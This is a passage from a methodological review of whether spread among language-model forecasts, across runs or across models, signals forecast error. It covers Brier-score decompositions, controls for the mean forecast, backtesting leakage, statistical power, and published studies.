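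If Gemini forecasts 0.70 and Haiku 0.40, the difference is +0.30 and the formula returns 0.57. Swapping the forecasts changes the difference to −0.30 and the result to 0.43, although the spread is 0.15 in both cases. The formula therefore can't serve as a measure of uncertainty, because its result depends on which model's forecast is higher.

Subtracting one model's forecast from another's can help if the subtracted forecast mostly reflects a bias that both models share. Suppose Haiku's high forecasts come mainly from a bias toward Yes that Gemini partly shares. A forecast of 0.80 from Gemini is then stronger evidence for Yes when Haiku's forecast is 0.50 than when it is also 0.80. Logistic regression did something similar, giving nine of the fifteen models a negative weight.

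Always answering 0.50 would have achieved nearly nine-tenths of the two-model formula's improvement over the plain average. The formula can never return a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, so it avoids the large penalties for confident mistakes whether or not the difference between the models is informative. Douven derived the formula from data that included about half of the 94 questions, so its score is not a fully independent test.

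Logistic regression passed a fairer test, since it was fitted only to the earlier questions. Given one event that happened and one that did not, it ranked the one that happened higher about 63% of the time. The plain average did so about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. But logistic regression had a lower error than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large improvements on a minority of them.

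### Spread and uncorrelated errors

Douven distinguishes two meanings of "diversity". One is spread, the distance between forecasts on a single question. The other is how weakly the models' errors are correlated across many questions. A user can measure spread immediately, but needs resolved questions to measure the correlation.

The size of the spread between two models doesn't determine whether their errors are independent. If one model's forecast is always 0.20 higher than the other's, their spread is 0.10 on every question, yet their errors are perfectly correlated. Averaging the forecasts would still change the score, but the spread is the same on easy and hard questions, so it can't be used to tell which forecasts to doubt. Conversely, two excellent models might deviate independently from the true probability but each stay within 0.02 of it, so their spread would be tiny.

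In Douven's data, logistic regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with those of the others (a rank correlation of 0.48). The size of a model's weight had almost no relation to its individual accuracy (−0.08). This is evidence that uncorrelated errors make a model useful in a combination, but it doesn't show whether the combined forecast is better or worse on questions where the models are far apart. Douven cites a 2021 study by Reia and Fontanari in which a greater spread among forecasts went with a larger error in the collective forecast. Spread would have to track error in this way to work as a warning signal, but the forecasters in that study were not language models.

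### Adding weaker models

In FutureEval, teams of bots did worse when they grew large by adding less accurate members. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 tournament, teams of 30 or more bots did worse against the professional forecasters than the ten best bots did. In the spring tournament, which had 173 bots, the top two together beat the best one alone, teams of up to ten performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

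Weak models in a pool can distort the spread even more than they distort the combined forecast. Suppose a pool has nine good models and one that forecasts 0.10 for every question. When the nine all forecast 0.80, the spread is 0.21, and when they all forecast 0.10, it is zero. The spread then measures only how far the good models' forecast is from 0.10.

Missing answers can also distort the spread between models. Schoenegger and colleagues collected only 1,007 of a possible 1,116 forecasts, partly because some models refused certain questions and others had technical faults. If an erratic model refuses questions about a war, its absence will narrow the spread on those questions. Comparing between-model spread across questions therefore requires using the same models on every question or correcting for the missing ones.

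## Testing the signal on resolved questions

Testing whether the spread predicts error requires hundreds of questions with known outcomes. Scoring single samples instead of their mean, or ignoring how close the forecasts are to 50%, can produce a strong correlation between spread and error even when the spread adds nothing to what the user already knows.

### A procedure

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider it the gold standard to forecast questions that haven't resolved yet, wait for the outcomes and then score the forecasts. For a test of spread, the steps would be:

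1. Collect open questions with clear resolution rules and posted closing dates.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature, search tools and number of runs. Choose one measure of spread and one main analysis.
3. Run the system and store every sampled forecast, together with the market price, the question type and the days left until closing. Record failed runs as failures, not as forecasts of 0.50.
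4. Wait until every question has passed its closing date.
5. Score the forecasts and run the main analysis. Label any other analysis as exploratory.

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark, already works much like this. It adds 20 events a day from prediction markets, collects forecasts at times set in advance, logs them and scores them after the events resolve (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). But it gives every model the same search results and market prices, so repeated runs would vary only in their reasoning, and the visible price would probably narrow their spread.

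Choosing the analysis in advance matters because five measures of spread, three definitions of error and four analyses make 60 combinations, and about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) gives an example of a strict rule set beforehand. In its main tests, the chosen predictor passed only if all 162 answers were complete and it beat three simple baselines on two scores. An equivalent rule for spread would require it to improve predictions of error on later questions over those made from the mean forecast alone.

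Stopping before the questions' closing dates would bias the sample. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes at any time, but it usually resolves No only at the deadline, so the early results contain too many Yes outcomes. Results also come in slowly. *AIA Forecaster* sampled 250 open markets a night for a week in August 2025, and only 64 had closed five days after the last night. The system scored 0.100 on those 64 and the market price scored 0.111, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few questions.

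### Three kinds of error

For one question, let m be the mean of the sampled forecasts, v their variance and y the outcome. The average squared error of a single sample is (m − y)² + v, by the ambiguity decomposition. This error rises with the spread almost by construction, because it includes v.

Suppose the mean forecasts score 0.15 on average whether the spread is 0.05 or 0.25, so the spread does not predict the error of the mean. Single samples would still score 0.1525 on average at the narrow spread and 0.2125 at the wide one, which is 39% worse. The resulting correlation between spread and single-sample error would show only that averaging helps more when the samples differ more. Users rarely need to predict the error of a single sample, because they act on the mean.

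The error of the mean forecast, (m − y)², leaves out v. It is the right target for predicting which forecasts will score badly, whatever the reason. But it includes irreducible uncertainty, so a forecast of 50% for a fair coin toss counts as bad even though 50% is the correct probability.

Excess error is the forecast's squared error minus that of a baseline forecast b on the same question, or (m − y)² − (b − y)². If q is the true probability, the expected excess error is (m − q)² − (b − q)², because the irreducible uncertainty q(1 − q) cancels. For a forecast of 0.70 and a market price of 0.60, the excess error is −0.07 if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. If the market price equals the true probability, the expected excess error is 0.01, the squared distance between the forecast and the price. Excess error is the best target for finding questions where the system itself does badly.

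The baseline must vary with the difficulty of the question, because subtracting a constant, such as the squared error of 0.25 from always answering 0.50, would not change how the questions rank. ForecastBench uses a more informative adjustment, which Murphy describes. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price. Questions from data series have no market price, so it subtracts an estimate of difficulty based on all the forecasters' scores.

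A price is a poor baseline if the system's input includes it. When the system copies the price, both the spread and the excess error will be close to zero, and when it deviates from the price, both can be larger. Withholding the price from the runs avoids this problem.

A researcher can also use the price for a preliminary test before any question resolves. If the price equals the true probability, the expected excess error is (m − b)², which can be calculated immediately. In the live test of *AIA Forecaster*, the average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it, although the system could not see prices in either case. A researcher could check in the same way whether forecasts with wide spreads are further from the price. However, this test would count a forecast as wrong if it correctly disagreed with a mistaken price.

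### What the user already knows

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system forecasts 200 questions. On 100 of them the mean forecast is 0.50 and the spread is 0.15. On the other 100 the mean is 0.05 and the spread is 0.03.

| Questions | Mean forecast | Spread | Events that happen | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.0475 |

The spread separates the two groups perfectly, and its rank correlation with error is 0.89. But m(1 − m), the expected score of a calibrated forecast, separates them equally well when m is the mean forecast, so a user who knows the mean learns nothing more from the spread.

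A little algebra shows what a useful signal would look like. Take all the questions with the same mean forecast m, and let f be the share that resolve Yes. Their average score is f(1 − m)² + (1 − f)m², which simplifies to

m² + (1 − 2m)f.

Once m is known, the score depends only on f. Spread therefore adds information about the error of the mean only if questions with the same mean forecast resolve Yes at different rates when the spread is wide and when it is narrow. Suppose a system forecasts 0.30 on many questions, and 30% of the events with a narrow spread happen, compared with 40% of those with a wide spread. The average scores are then 0.21 and 0.25, and a user who knew only the mean could not have predicted that difference. At a mean of 0.50, the second term is zero and every forecast scores 0.25, so no signal can help predict the error.

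The test also needs to control for the market price where there is one, because a price near 50% also marks a question as uncertain and the user can look it up. Question type matters too. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models without search on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite pattern, scoring 0.229 on geopolitics and 0.208 on sports. Only 34 of the questions were about geopolitics, so these figures are imprecise, but they are a reason to estimate the effect of question type separately for each system.

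Differences between questions can also be much larger than differences between systems. Murphy compared five runs of 12 versions of a forecasting agent on 400 questions. The question accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, and the agent version for only 3%. The rest included differences between runs. Part of the 62% is luck, since an unlikely outcome worsens every version's score on that question.

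Time to resolution is another possible confounder. *AIA Forecaster* turned each of 322 markets into five questions by asking for a forecast on five dates, as early as 90 days before the close for some markets and as late as one day before. News tends to settle a question as its closing date approaches, which can shrink both the spread and the error. A correlation between them across all five dates might then reflect only how much time was left. A control for time left should use the posted closing date, because nobody knows the actual resolution date when making the forecast. The actual date can also reveal the answer, since a question about whether something will happen by a deadline almost certainly resolved Yes if it resolved early.

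### Four analyses

The simplest analysis is rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of questions by spread matches their ranking by error, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). It works with any measure of spread and doesn't assume a straight-line relationship. On its own, it can't separate the effect of the spread from that of the mean forecast, as the 0.89 in the example shows. Calculating it within narrow bands of the mean forecast, or using excess error, largely avoids this problem.

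A table of error by spread quartile shows how much error varies with spread. The hypothetical results below cover 400 questions, with 100 in each quartile.

| Spread quartile | Brier score of the mean forecast | Average m(1 − m) | Brier score of the market price | Excess error over the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
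| Widest | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The Brier score is four times as high in the widest quartile as in the narrowest. Most of that increase also appears in the m(1 − m) column, which uses only the mean forecast, and in the market's score. In the last row, however, the system does worse than its own mean forecasts imply and clearly worse than the market. A user might therefore distrust forecasts in the widest quartile but would have little reason to distinguish between the other three.

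A regression can include all the controls at once. The researcher fits two regressions to squared error on earlier questions. The first uses m(1 − m), the market price, the question type and the time left as predictors, and the second adds the spread. Both then predict squared errors on later questions. If the second is no more accurate, the spread gives users no reliable extra information about error. Comparing the regressions on the earlier questions would favour the second, because an extra variable can't make the fit worse.

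If the system is overconfident or too cautious, m(1 − m) is the wrong expected score, and the regression may attribute to the spread an error that depends only on the mean. Estimating a separate average error for each band of m reduces this problem. Related questions must also stay on the same side of the split between earlier and later data. In one of Murphy's calibration tests, the data used for fitting could include other dates for the same question, which Murphy notes may have made the results optimistic.

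A retention curve shows how the average error changes as the user discards the least trusted forecasts. The researcher drops the questions with the widest spread first and plots the average error of the remaining forecasts against the share kept. In the hypothetical table, the average Brier score is 0.145 with all the forecasts, 0.113 with three-quarters of them and 0.085 with half.

The downward slope alone proves little, because the user may just be keeping the easy questions. The plot needs a second curve that drops the forecasts closest to 50% first. In the example with 200 calibrated questions, the two curves would be identical. A retention curve for excess error also helps. In the hypothetical table, average excess error falls from about 0.023 for all forecasts to 0.01 without the widest quartile, so dropping that quartile removes more than half of the system's disadvantage against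 the market.

### How many questions it takes

Scores on single questions are very noisy. A forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. In the example where 30% of narrow-spread events and 40% of wide-spread events happen, the correlation between spread and error is only about 0.10 with half the questions in each group. A correlation that looks negligible can therefore reflect a useful difference in error.

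A test needs about 780 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the 5% significance level. It needs about 190 for a correlation of 0.20, and more than 3,000 for one of 0.05. These numbers assume that the researcher knows the true spread on each question. If estimating the spread from five runs shrinks a correlation of 0.10 to 0.078, as in the earlier example of measurement noise, the test needs about 1,300 questions. With ten runs, it needs about 1,000.

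Many benchmarks are too small for this. The 50-round evaluation in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, has only marginal statistical power at the scores that good forecasters typically reach. Comparing excess errors reduces the noise, because a surprising outcome worsens both the system's score and the baseline's. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation due to luck of less than δ/√N. If the system and the market typically differed by 0.25 in the widest quartile of the hypothetical table, this standard deviation would be less than 0.025, and the excess error of 0.06 there would be more than twice as large.

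Questions with a common cause provide less information than their number suggests. An unexpected election result can settle dozens of questions about ministers, budgets and treaties at once. The required number of questions grows by a factor of about

1 + (n − 1)ρₑρₛ,

where n is the number of questions in each related group, ρₑ is the correlation between their errors and ρₛ is the correlation between their spreads. The 1,610 market questions for *AIA Forecaster* come from 322 markets, with five dates for each, and all five have the same outcome. If ρₑ were 0.8 and ρₛ were 0.5, the factor would be 2.6, and the 1,610 questions would be worth about 620 independent ones. The dataset of Yang and colleagues has 72,136 yes-or-no markets but only 1,367 events. One event can include a market for every basketball team that might win a championship, and only one of them can resolve Yes.

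Confidence intervals should reflect this grouping. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new dataset at random from the original and recalculates the result. It draws whole families of related questions rather than single questions, so translations and repeats of a question stay together. Its intervals are still rough because there are only nine families. A test of spread could group questions by event, or by the election or court ruling they depend on.

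### When the model already knows the answer

Waiting for hundreds of questions to resolve can take months or years, so researchers usually test on past questions and try to restrict the system to information from before the outcome. This is called backtesting. If the outcome leaks through anyway, it improves the scores and can also create a relationship between spread and error that won't exist on new questions.

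Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift in the forecast toward the outcome y. If the model would forecast h without leaked information, its actual forecast is (1 − w)h + wy, where w runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete recall). This multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)², so a weight of 0.5 reduces the score by three-quarters.

If the same pull acts on every run, it also multiplies the spread by 1 − w. Suppose the runs would have had a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.10, and the event happened. With w = 0.5, the mean becomes 0.80, the spread 0.05, and the score falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Because a model remembers some outcomes better than others, w varies between questions, and narrow spreads will tend to go with small errors even if the two would have been unrelated without leakage. The controls don't remove this effect. For a mean of 0.80,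 m(1 − m) is 0.16, so with an actual score of 0.04, the narrow spread appears to have predicted an unusually small error.

Leaked search results can have the opposite effect when only some runs find them, widening the spread while improving the forecast. Suppose five runs would all have answered 0.40 for an event that happened, but two find an article reporting the outcome and answer 0.98. The mean rises to 0.63 and its score improves from 0.36 to 0.14, while the spread grows from zero to 0.28.

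Douven found signs that leakage can distort a comparison of models. On 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models running locally had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of ten larger cloud models. Many of those questions had resolved before some of the models' training data ended. On 94 clean questions, which resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Some of the clean questions were newly collected, but the gap was still only 13.4% on the 48 from the original set. The ranking of individual models also changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.53 between the two sets.

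Leakage was hard to recognise from the forecasts alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of later ones, but its forecasts were not significantly closer to 0 or 1 on the earlier questions. Two Gemini models made more extreme forecasts on pre-cutoff questions. Douven collected one forecast per model, so these results show how leakage may affect error but not how it affects the spread between runs.

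Douven attributes the shrinking gap to leakage, but part of it may arise because a model's training data contain more background on events near its cutoff, even if they don't include the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. Comparing scores before and after a cutoff therefore can't show how much leakage there was, and similar scores on both sides don't prove that a test is free of leakage.

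Leakage may also affect disagreement between models. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between different models' squared errors averaged 0.42 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those from June 30, 2025 onward. This may be because some models remembered older outcomes that others had missed, which would make them disagree more on older questions. The later set was not entirely free of leakage either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a listed cutoff of January 2026, well after the date when the study starts treating questions as new.

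### Keeping the outcome out

A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what its training data covers. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023. The model reported no meeting until they told it that its cutoff was November, and then it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a possible visit. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

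Researchers can also test a model's memory directly. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central bank statements, gives the models only a date and asks about an outcome they could know only from later text. Zhang and Stadie compare the model with a similar one whose earlier training cutoff means it can't have seen the answers to the same questions. If the two models' knowledge would otherwise fade at the same rate, an extra advantage for the later-cutoff model on the older questions indicates leakage. A researcher testing spread could rerun the analysis without the questions that the model appears to remember.

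Search needs separate safeguards because date filters often fail. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January through September 2024. One result, dated January, highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October. Web pages change without getting a new date, and search engines may rank old articles by what later turned out to be important.

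Murphy uses four safeguards: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that checks the results for later information, date limits on the data tools, and a block on pages that might show the answer. In an audit, a second language model flagged 1.5% of the results that got through. These results affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%. The share of questions affected is more relevant to a test of spread because one leaked result can shift a run. The filter also removed 577 results that were clean according to the audit, about 30% of all the clean ones.

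The effect of leaked search results can vary greatly between models. The *AIA Forecaster* team estimated that about 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. Replacing the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 0.50 raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the system appeared to achieve a record score of 0.1076, but that score was misleading because about 17% of the model's news queries had returned information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

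A model can sometimes infer the answer from the question and the test date, even without search. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021 and used in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved Yes, and a model that knows the test date can work out that the answer is No. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. All the runs could agree on such a question and be right without any forecasting skill. A test can avoid this by using only questions that could have resolved either Yes or No by the test date.

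Open questions avoid all these problems because their outcomes don't exist yet. One compromise is to use past questions to choose the measure of spread and fit the regression, then test both, unchanged, on open questions. If the relationship is much weaker on the open questions, leakage is a likely explanation, though a different mix of topics or closing dates could also be the cause.

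## What the tests have found

Few researchers have directly tested whether the spread among one model's forecasts predicts its Brier score. In the clearest test so far, error tended to rise with the spread, but the researchers did not control for the mean forecast, so the spread may have given no information about error beyond what the mean gave. Other studies are less direct. Some measure a different kind of disagreement instead of the spread across repeated runs, and others use stock returns, market volatility or questions with known answers instead of future yes-or-no events. In the best-controlled of these studies, which looked at returns, disagreement mostly identified assets that were hard for anyone to predict.

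### Repeated forecasts on 1,614 resolved questions

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested this signal directly in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. They collected binary questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, mostly about politics and economics, and tested seven models on the 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. All the models' training data ended before August 2025, which rules out the most obvious leakage. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 three times per question and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models ten times each. They then ranked the questions by the variance of the sampled forecasts and plotted how the Brier score changed along that ranking, using a moving average over 300 questions.

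The variance among the models' sampled forecasts predicted forecast error better than the confidence the models stated when asked. Errors tended to be smaller where the samples agreed closely, but the difference between a wide spread and a very wide one was less informative.

Dai and colleagues show this only as curves, without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. The smoothing averages 300 scores at a time, which leaves only about five separate groups of questions. If four-fifths of the forecasts score 0.04 and the rest score 0.60, which roughly fits the models' accuracy, each average has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.025, so small bumps and dips in the curves mean little.

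They also do not state which forecast's score they plot. If they plot a single forecast's score, part of the rise is automatic, because that score includes the variance of the samples.

The failure to control for the mean forecast matters more. Since 83% of the test events did not happen, many forecasts were probably close to 0, where both the spread and the error tend to be small. A user might have predicted much of the rise in error from the mean forecast alone.

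The same effect could explain why the relationship weakened at the high end. Once the ranking reaches questions with forecasts near 0.50, the mean forecast's score has little room to rise. Shared errors could also explain it, since a model can be confidently wrong on questions where its samples agree. The published curves are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

These models were also poor forecasters. Since 17% of the events happened, answering 0.17 every time would have scored 0.141, better than any of the models. Their single forecasts scored between 0.146 and 0.185, and the means of their samples scored between 0.143 and 0.169. Nobody knew the 17% rate in advance, but the comparison shows how much of the error came from forecasts that were too high or too extreme. The spread may behave differently in current systems, which search for evidence and make fewer mistakes of this kind.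 Claude's results are even weaker evidence, because three samples give only a crude estimate of the spread.

The team's main proposal is to train a small language model as an alternative to sampling. This model reads the question and another model's forecast, then returns a distribution over the event's probability. The team trained it on outcomes and on the distribution of human forecasts for each question. The variance of its distribution tracked forecast error more consistently than the variance of the sampled forecasts did, across all the models tested.

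That advantage may also come from the mean. The distributions are mixtures of five beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The variance of a single beta distribution with mean m is

m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1),

where α and β are the two numbers that set its shape. If α + β were the same for every question, this variance would rank questions purely by how close the mean was to 0.50. The relationship is looser for a mixture, but a fair comparison would still have to show that the variance predicts error among questions with similar means.

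The human forecasts also tended to have larger errors where the variance was higher. However, 1,194 of the 1,614 test questions came from Polymarket, which has prices but no individual forecasts. For those questions, the team used the variation in the market price between opening and closing, which isn't evidence about disagreement between people. Someone making a forecast halfway through that period also cannot know how much the price will move afterwards.

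The models' stated confidence was a noisy signal here, and lower confidence generally did not go with a higher (worse) Brier score. In the World Cup forecasts that Schröder and colleagues collected, however, stated confidence did separate forecasts that scored well from those that scored badly. The two results are compatible if stated confidence mostly duplicates information already in the forecast.

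### Spread reported as stability

Several teams have the data to test directly whether spread signals forecast error, but have used it for other purposes. Cao and colleagues ran their system five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 0.10 on at least 94% of the questions. They present these figures as evidence that the forecasts are reproducible.

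A system that gives similar forecasts each time can still be wrong each time. The data would also allow only a weak test of whether spread predicts error. A rule that flagged spreads above 0.10 would pick out two or three of the 50 questions. A correlation across all 50 would need a true value of about 0.4 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, and the earlier calculations suggest that a useful relationship could be much weaker than that.

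*AIA Forecaster* has much better data, with 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 market questions. Even if those questions carry only as much information as about 620 independent ones, they could reveal a correlation between spread and error as small as about 0.11. But the paper's tests of whether one forecaster beats another resample the questions without accounting for variation in the models' outputs, so they don't use the spread.

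Murphy comes closer to a test. It had a rule that could pull a forecast towards 0.50 when the runs disagreed, but tuning on 400 questions set the pull to zero. This is weak evidence that disagreement between runs did not indicate overconfident forecasts in that system.

### Contradictions between related forecasts

Forecasts of related events can contradict each other, and a researcher can measure the contradiction without waiting for any outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure it by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell a bet on each party for $0.60, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a profit of at least $0.20 whoever wins. The team found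 that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to have worse Brier scores.

This correlation compares forecasters with each other. A user who has already chosen a system needs to know which of its forecasts to doubt, and even a perfect correlation might not show this. The hypothetical table below splits each forecaster's questions into halves by the size of the contradiction.

| Forecaster | Average contradiction | Brier score, least contradictory half | Brier score, most contradictory half |
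|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Ranking the three forecasters by their contradictions gives the correct order, which would help someone choose between A and C. But C's most contradictory forecasts are no worse than its others, so checking for contradictions would not help someone who could use only C. Results between forecasters and within a single forecaster might well differ in practice. Testing this would require comparing forecasts within each forecaster, with the same controls as for the spread.

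Random variation probably accounts for part of the correlation. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, most of the contradiction between forecasts for a question and its opposite came from differences between single runs, and it shrank when they averaged ten runs. This variation also worsens the score of a single forecast. A forecaster whose runs vary widely will therefore tend to do badly on both consistency and accuracy, even if its runs vary just as much on the questions it forecasts well as on those it forecasts badly.

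A forecaster can also be consistent without being accurate. If it answers 0.50 to every question and to its opposite, each pair of probabilities correctly sums to 1, but its Brier score is 0.25. A model with an outdated rule about treaty votes can apply that rule consistently to a dozen related questions.

### Disagreement with the market

Another kind of disagreement that a user can see immediately is the gap between a model's forecast and a market price. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared models with prediction markets and found that the usefulness of this gap depended heavily on the price. When the price was close to a toss-up, the model did better than the market in 80.9% of 68 cases. When the price was close to certainty, the model did better in only 19.8% of 81 cases.

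Some of that contrast comes from how forecasts are scored. If the price is 0.50, any forecast on the right side of 0.50 beats it, so a model with no information would win about half the time. If the price is 0.97 and the model's forecast is 0.85, the model wins only if the event doesn't happen, which should be about 3% of the time if the price is accurate. A low share of wins is therefore normal when the price is close to 0 or 1 and the model's forecast is less extreme.

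A model can also win less often than the market and still have the better average score. In the same example, the model loses by about 0.02 when the event happens and wins by about 0.22 when it doesn't, so it would have the better average score if it won more than 9% of the time. Winning a fifth of such cases would be enough, though the balance would change if some of the wins came from forecasts slightly more extreme than the price.

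The result on toss-up markets is harder to dismiss, because 80.9% is well above one-half. The sample is still small, at 68 cases, and some of them may concern the same market or the same news. The result is also more relevant to where a model may have information that the market price doesn't reflect than to the spread among the model's own runs, because a model could return the same forecast every time and still be far from a price of 0.50.

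A gap of a given size between the model's forecast and the market price does not mean the same thing at every price. Disagreement favoured the model in toss-up markets but usually didn't in near-certain ones, so a test of spread that averaged over both kinds of market could hide the difference.

### Seven AI advisors and 928 stock and asset returns

Ramdowar has published the most careful test of whether disagreement predicts more than difficulty, though it uses returns instead of yes-or-no events. iPulse AI, an investment research platform, issued the forecasts in four batches between April and July 2026. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini each predicted an asset's return over roughly the next quarter. They represented seven investment frameworks, such as a contrarian one and one focused on technological change. Ramdowar averaged the predictions within each framework, then averaged the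 seven results, and measured disagreement as their standard deviation.

The main sample has 928 outcomes for 232 assets, most of them shares. Within each batch, Ramdowar sorted the assets into four equal groups by disagreement and compared the average forecast's error with that of a baseline that always predicted no change in price. Errors and volatility are in percentage points. Volatility is an estimate from about 60 days of earlier prices, scaled to the length of the forecast.

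| Disagreement | Earlier volatility | Error of "no change" | Error of the average forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 14.31 | 9.89 | 10.31 | +0.41 |
| Second quarter | 16.91 | 13.09 | 13.14 | +0.05 |
| Third quarter | 21.21 | 15.81 | 16.10 | +0.29 |
| Highest quarter | 30.03 | 21.15 | 21.05 | −0.10 |

The advisors' error doubled from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, but the error of the no-change forecast, which ignores the advisors, rose by slightly more. The advisors' error minus the no-change error changed by −0.52 points, with a 95% interval from −1.74 to 0.69. Disagreement identified the assets whose prices would move most, but did not clearly indicate where the advisors' judgment was worse.

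A forecaster could have identified most of those assets from their price history. Within each batch, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.69 with earlier volatility, and volatility was more closely related to the later error than disagreement was. In a regression that included both, along with recent price trends and forecast size, the coefficient was 0.006 for disagreement and 0.358 for volatility. Dividing each error by the asset's volatility nearly removed the pattern, leaving averages of 0.72 in the lowest quarter and 0.77 in the highest.

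Volatility has the same role here as closeness to 50% in a binary test, because disagreement and error both tend to rise with it.

Keeping only the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement cut the average error from 15.15 points to 10.31. Keeping the quarter for the least volatile assets instead cut it to 7.97. Without the first of the four batches, however, the advantage of volatility over disagreement shrank to 0.02 points. Selecting by volatility also did not make the advisors more useful, since the no-change forecast had an error of 8.00 on the low-volatility assets.

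Dividing disagreement by volatility, to correct for volatility's effect on disagreement, did not produce a useful score for selecting forecasts. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest ratio had an average error of 18.45 points, higher than the average for all forecasts, because dividing by high volatility gave many volatile assets low ratios even when their forecasts disagreed. A way of controlling for difficulty in an analysis may therefore not work as a score for ranking forecasts.

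Ramdowar also tested agreement on direction. The average forecast had the right direction 53.2% of the time when at least six of the seven frameworks agreed on whether the price would go up, go down or stay flat, and 44.1% of the time when fewer agreed. Using the most common direction among the seven instead of the direction of their average raised accuracy in the low-agreement group to 54.3%, and agreement no longer went with higher accuracy.

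The average and the majority can disagree on direction when a few advisors make large forecasts. If four advisors predict a gain of 2% and three predict a loss of 5%, the majority expects a rise but the average is a loss of 1%. The two differed in 108 cases, all in the low-agreement group. The apparent benefit of agreement came from a weakness in averaging when the advisors were divided. A similar check would be worthwhile for probabilities, because the mean, median and majority vote can also differ most when the runs are far apart.

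It is uncertain whether this result applies to better forecasters, because these advisors had almost no skill. The correlation between their average forecast and the actual return was 0.027, and their overall error of 15.15 points was no better than the 14.99 points from predicting no change. There were therefore few if any cases of good judgment for disagreement to identify. The forecasts were also small, typically about 3 points. The error of a 3% forecast can differ from the error of predicting no change by at most 3 points, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

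The four forecast periods overlap, so one market shock could affect all of them. The interval around the main result is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered. Ramdowar founded the company that develops iPulse AI and so has a commercial interest in it, although the results were not favorable to the product. All ten configurations used Gemini but had different instructions, so the spread combines sampling noise with the effect of those instructions.

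### Disagreement over the same text

Two other studies compare disagreement about a document with what financial markets did afterwards, with opposite results. Neither uses the model's forecast error as its outcome.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave models from seven providers the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls that large American companies held with analysts in 2024. The models scored each one on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and political risk. Their scores disagreed a great deal, with an average rank correlation between two models of 0.52. The correlation ranged from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for a measure that only required counting specific words and dividing by the length of the text.

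Boustanifar and Mansouri found no statistically significant relationship between the spread among the models and any of five later outcomes: the size of analysts' forecast errors, disagreement among analysts, trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between traders' buying and selling prices. If unclear calls had caused the models to disagree, investors and analysts should also have been divided over those calls.

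Their breakdown of the scores suggests why. About 34% of the variation came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models consistently scoring higher than others, and 32% from differences between models that varied from call to call. The consistent differences produce much the same spread on every call, so they don't help identify unclear calls. The remaining disagreement seems to depend more on the models than on the company. Known features of the companies and texts, combined with the similarity of the models' written justifications, explained only 20% of the variation in spread.

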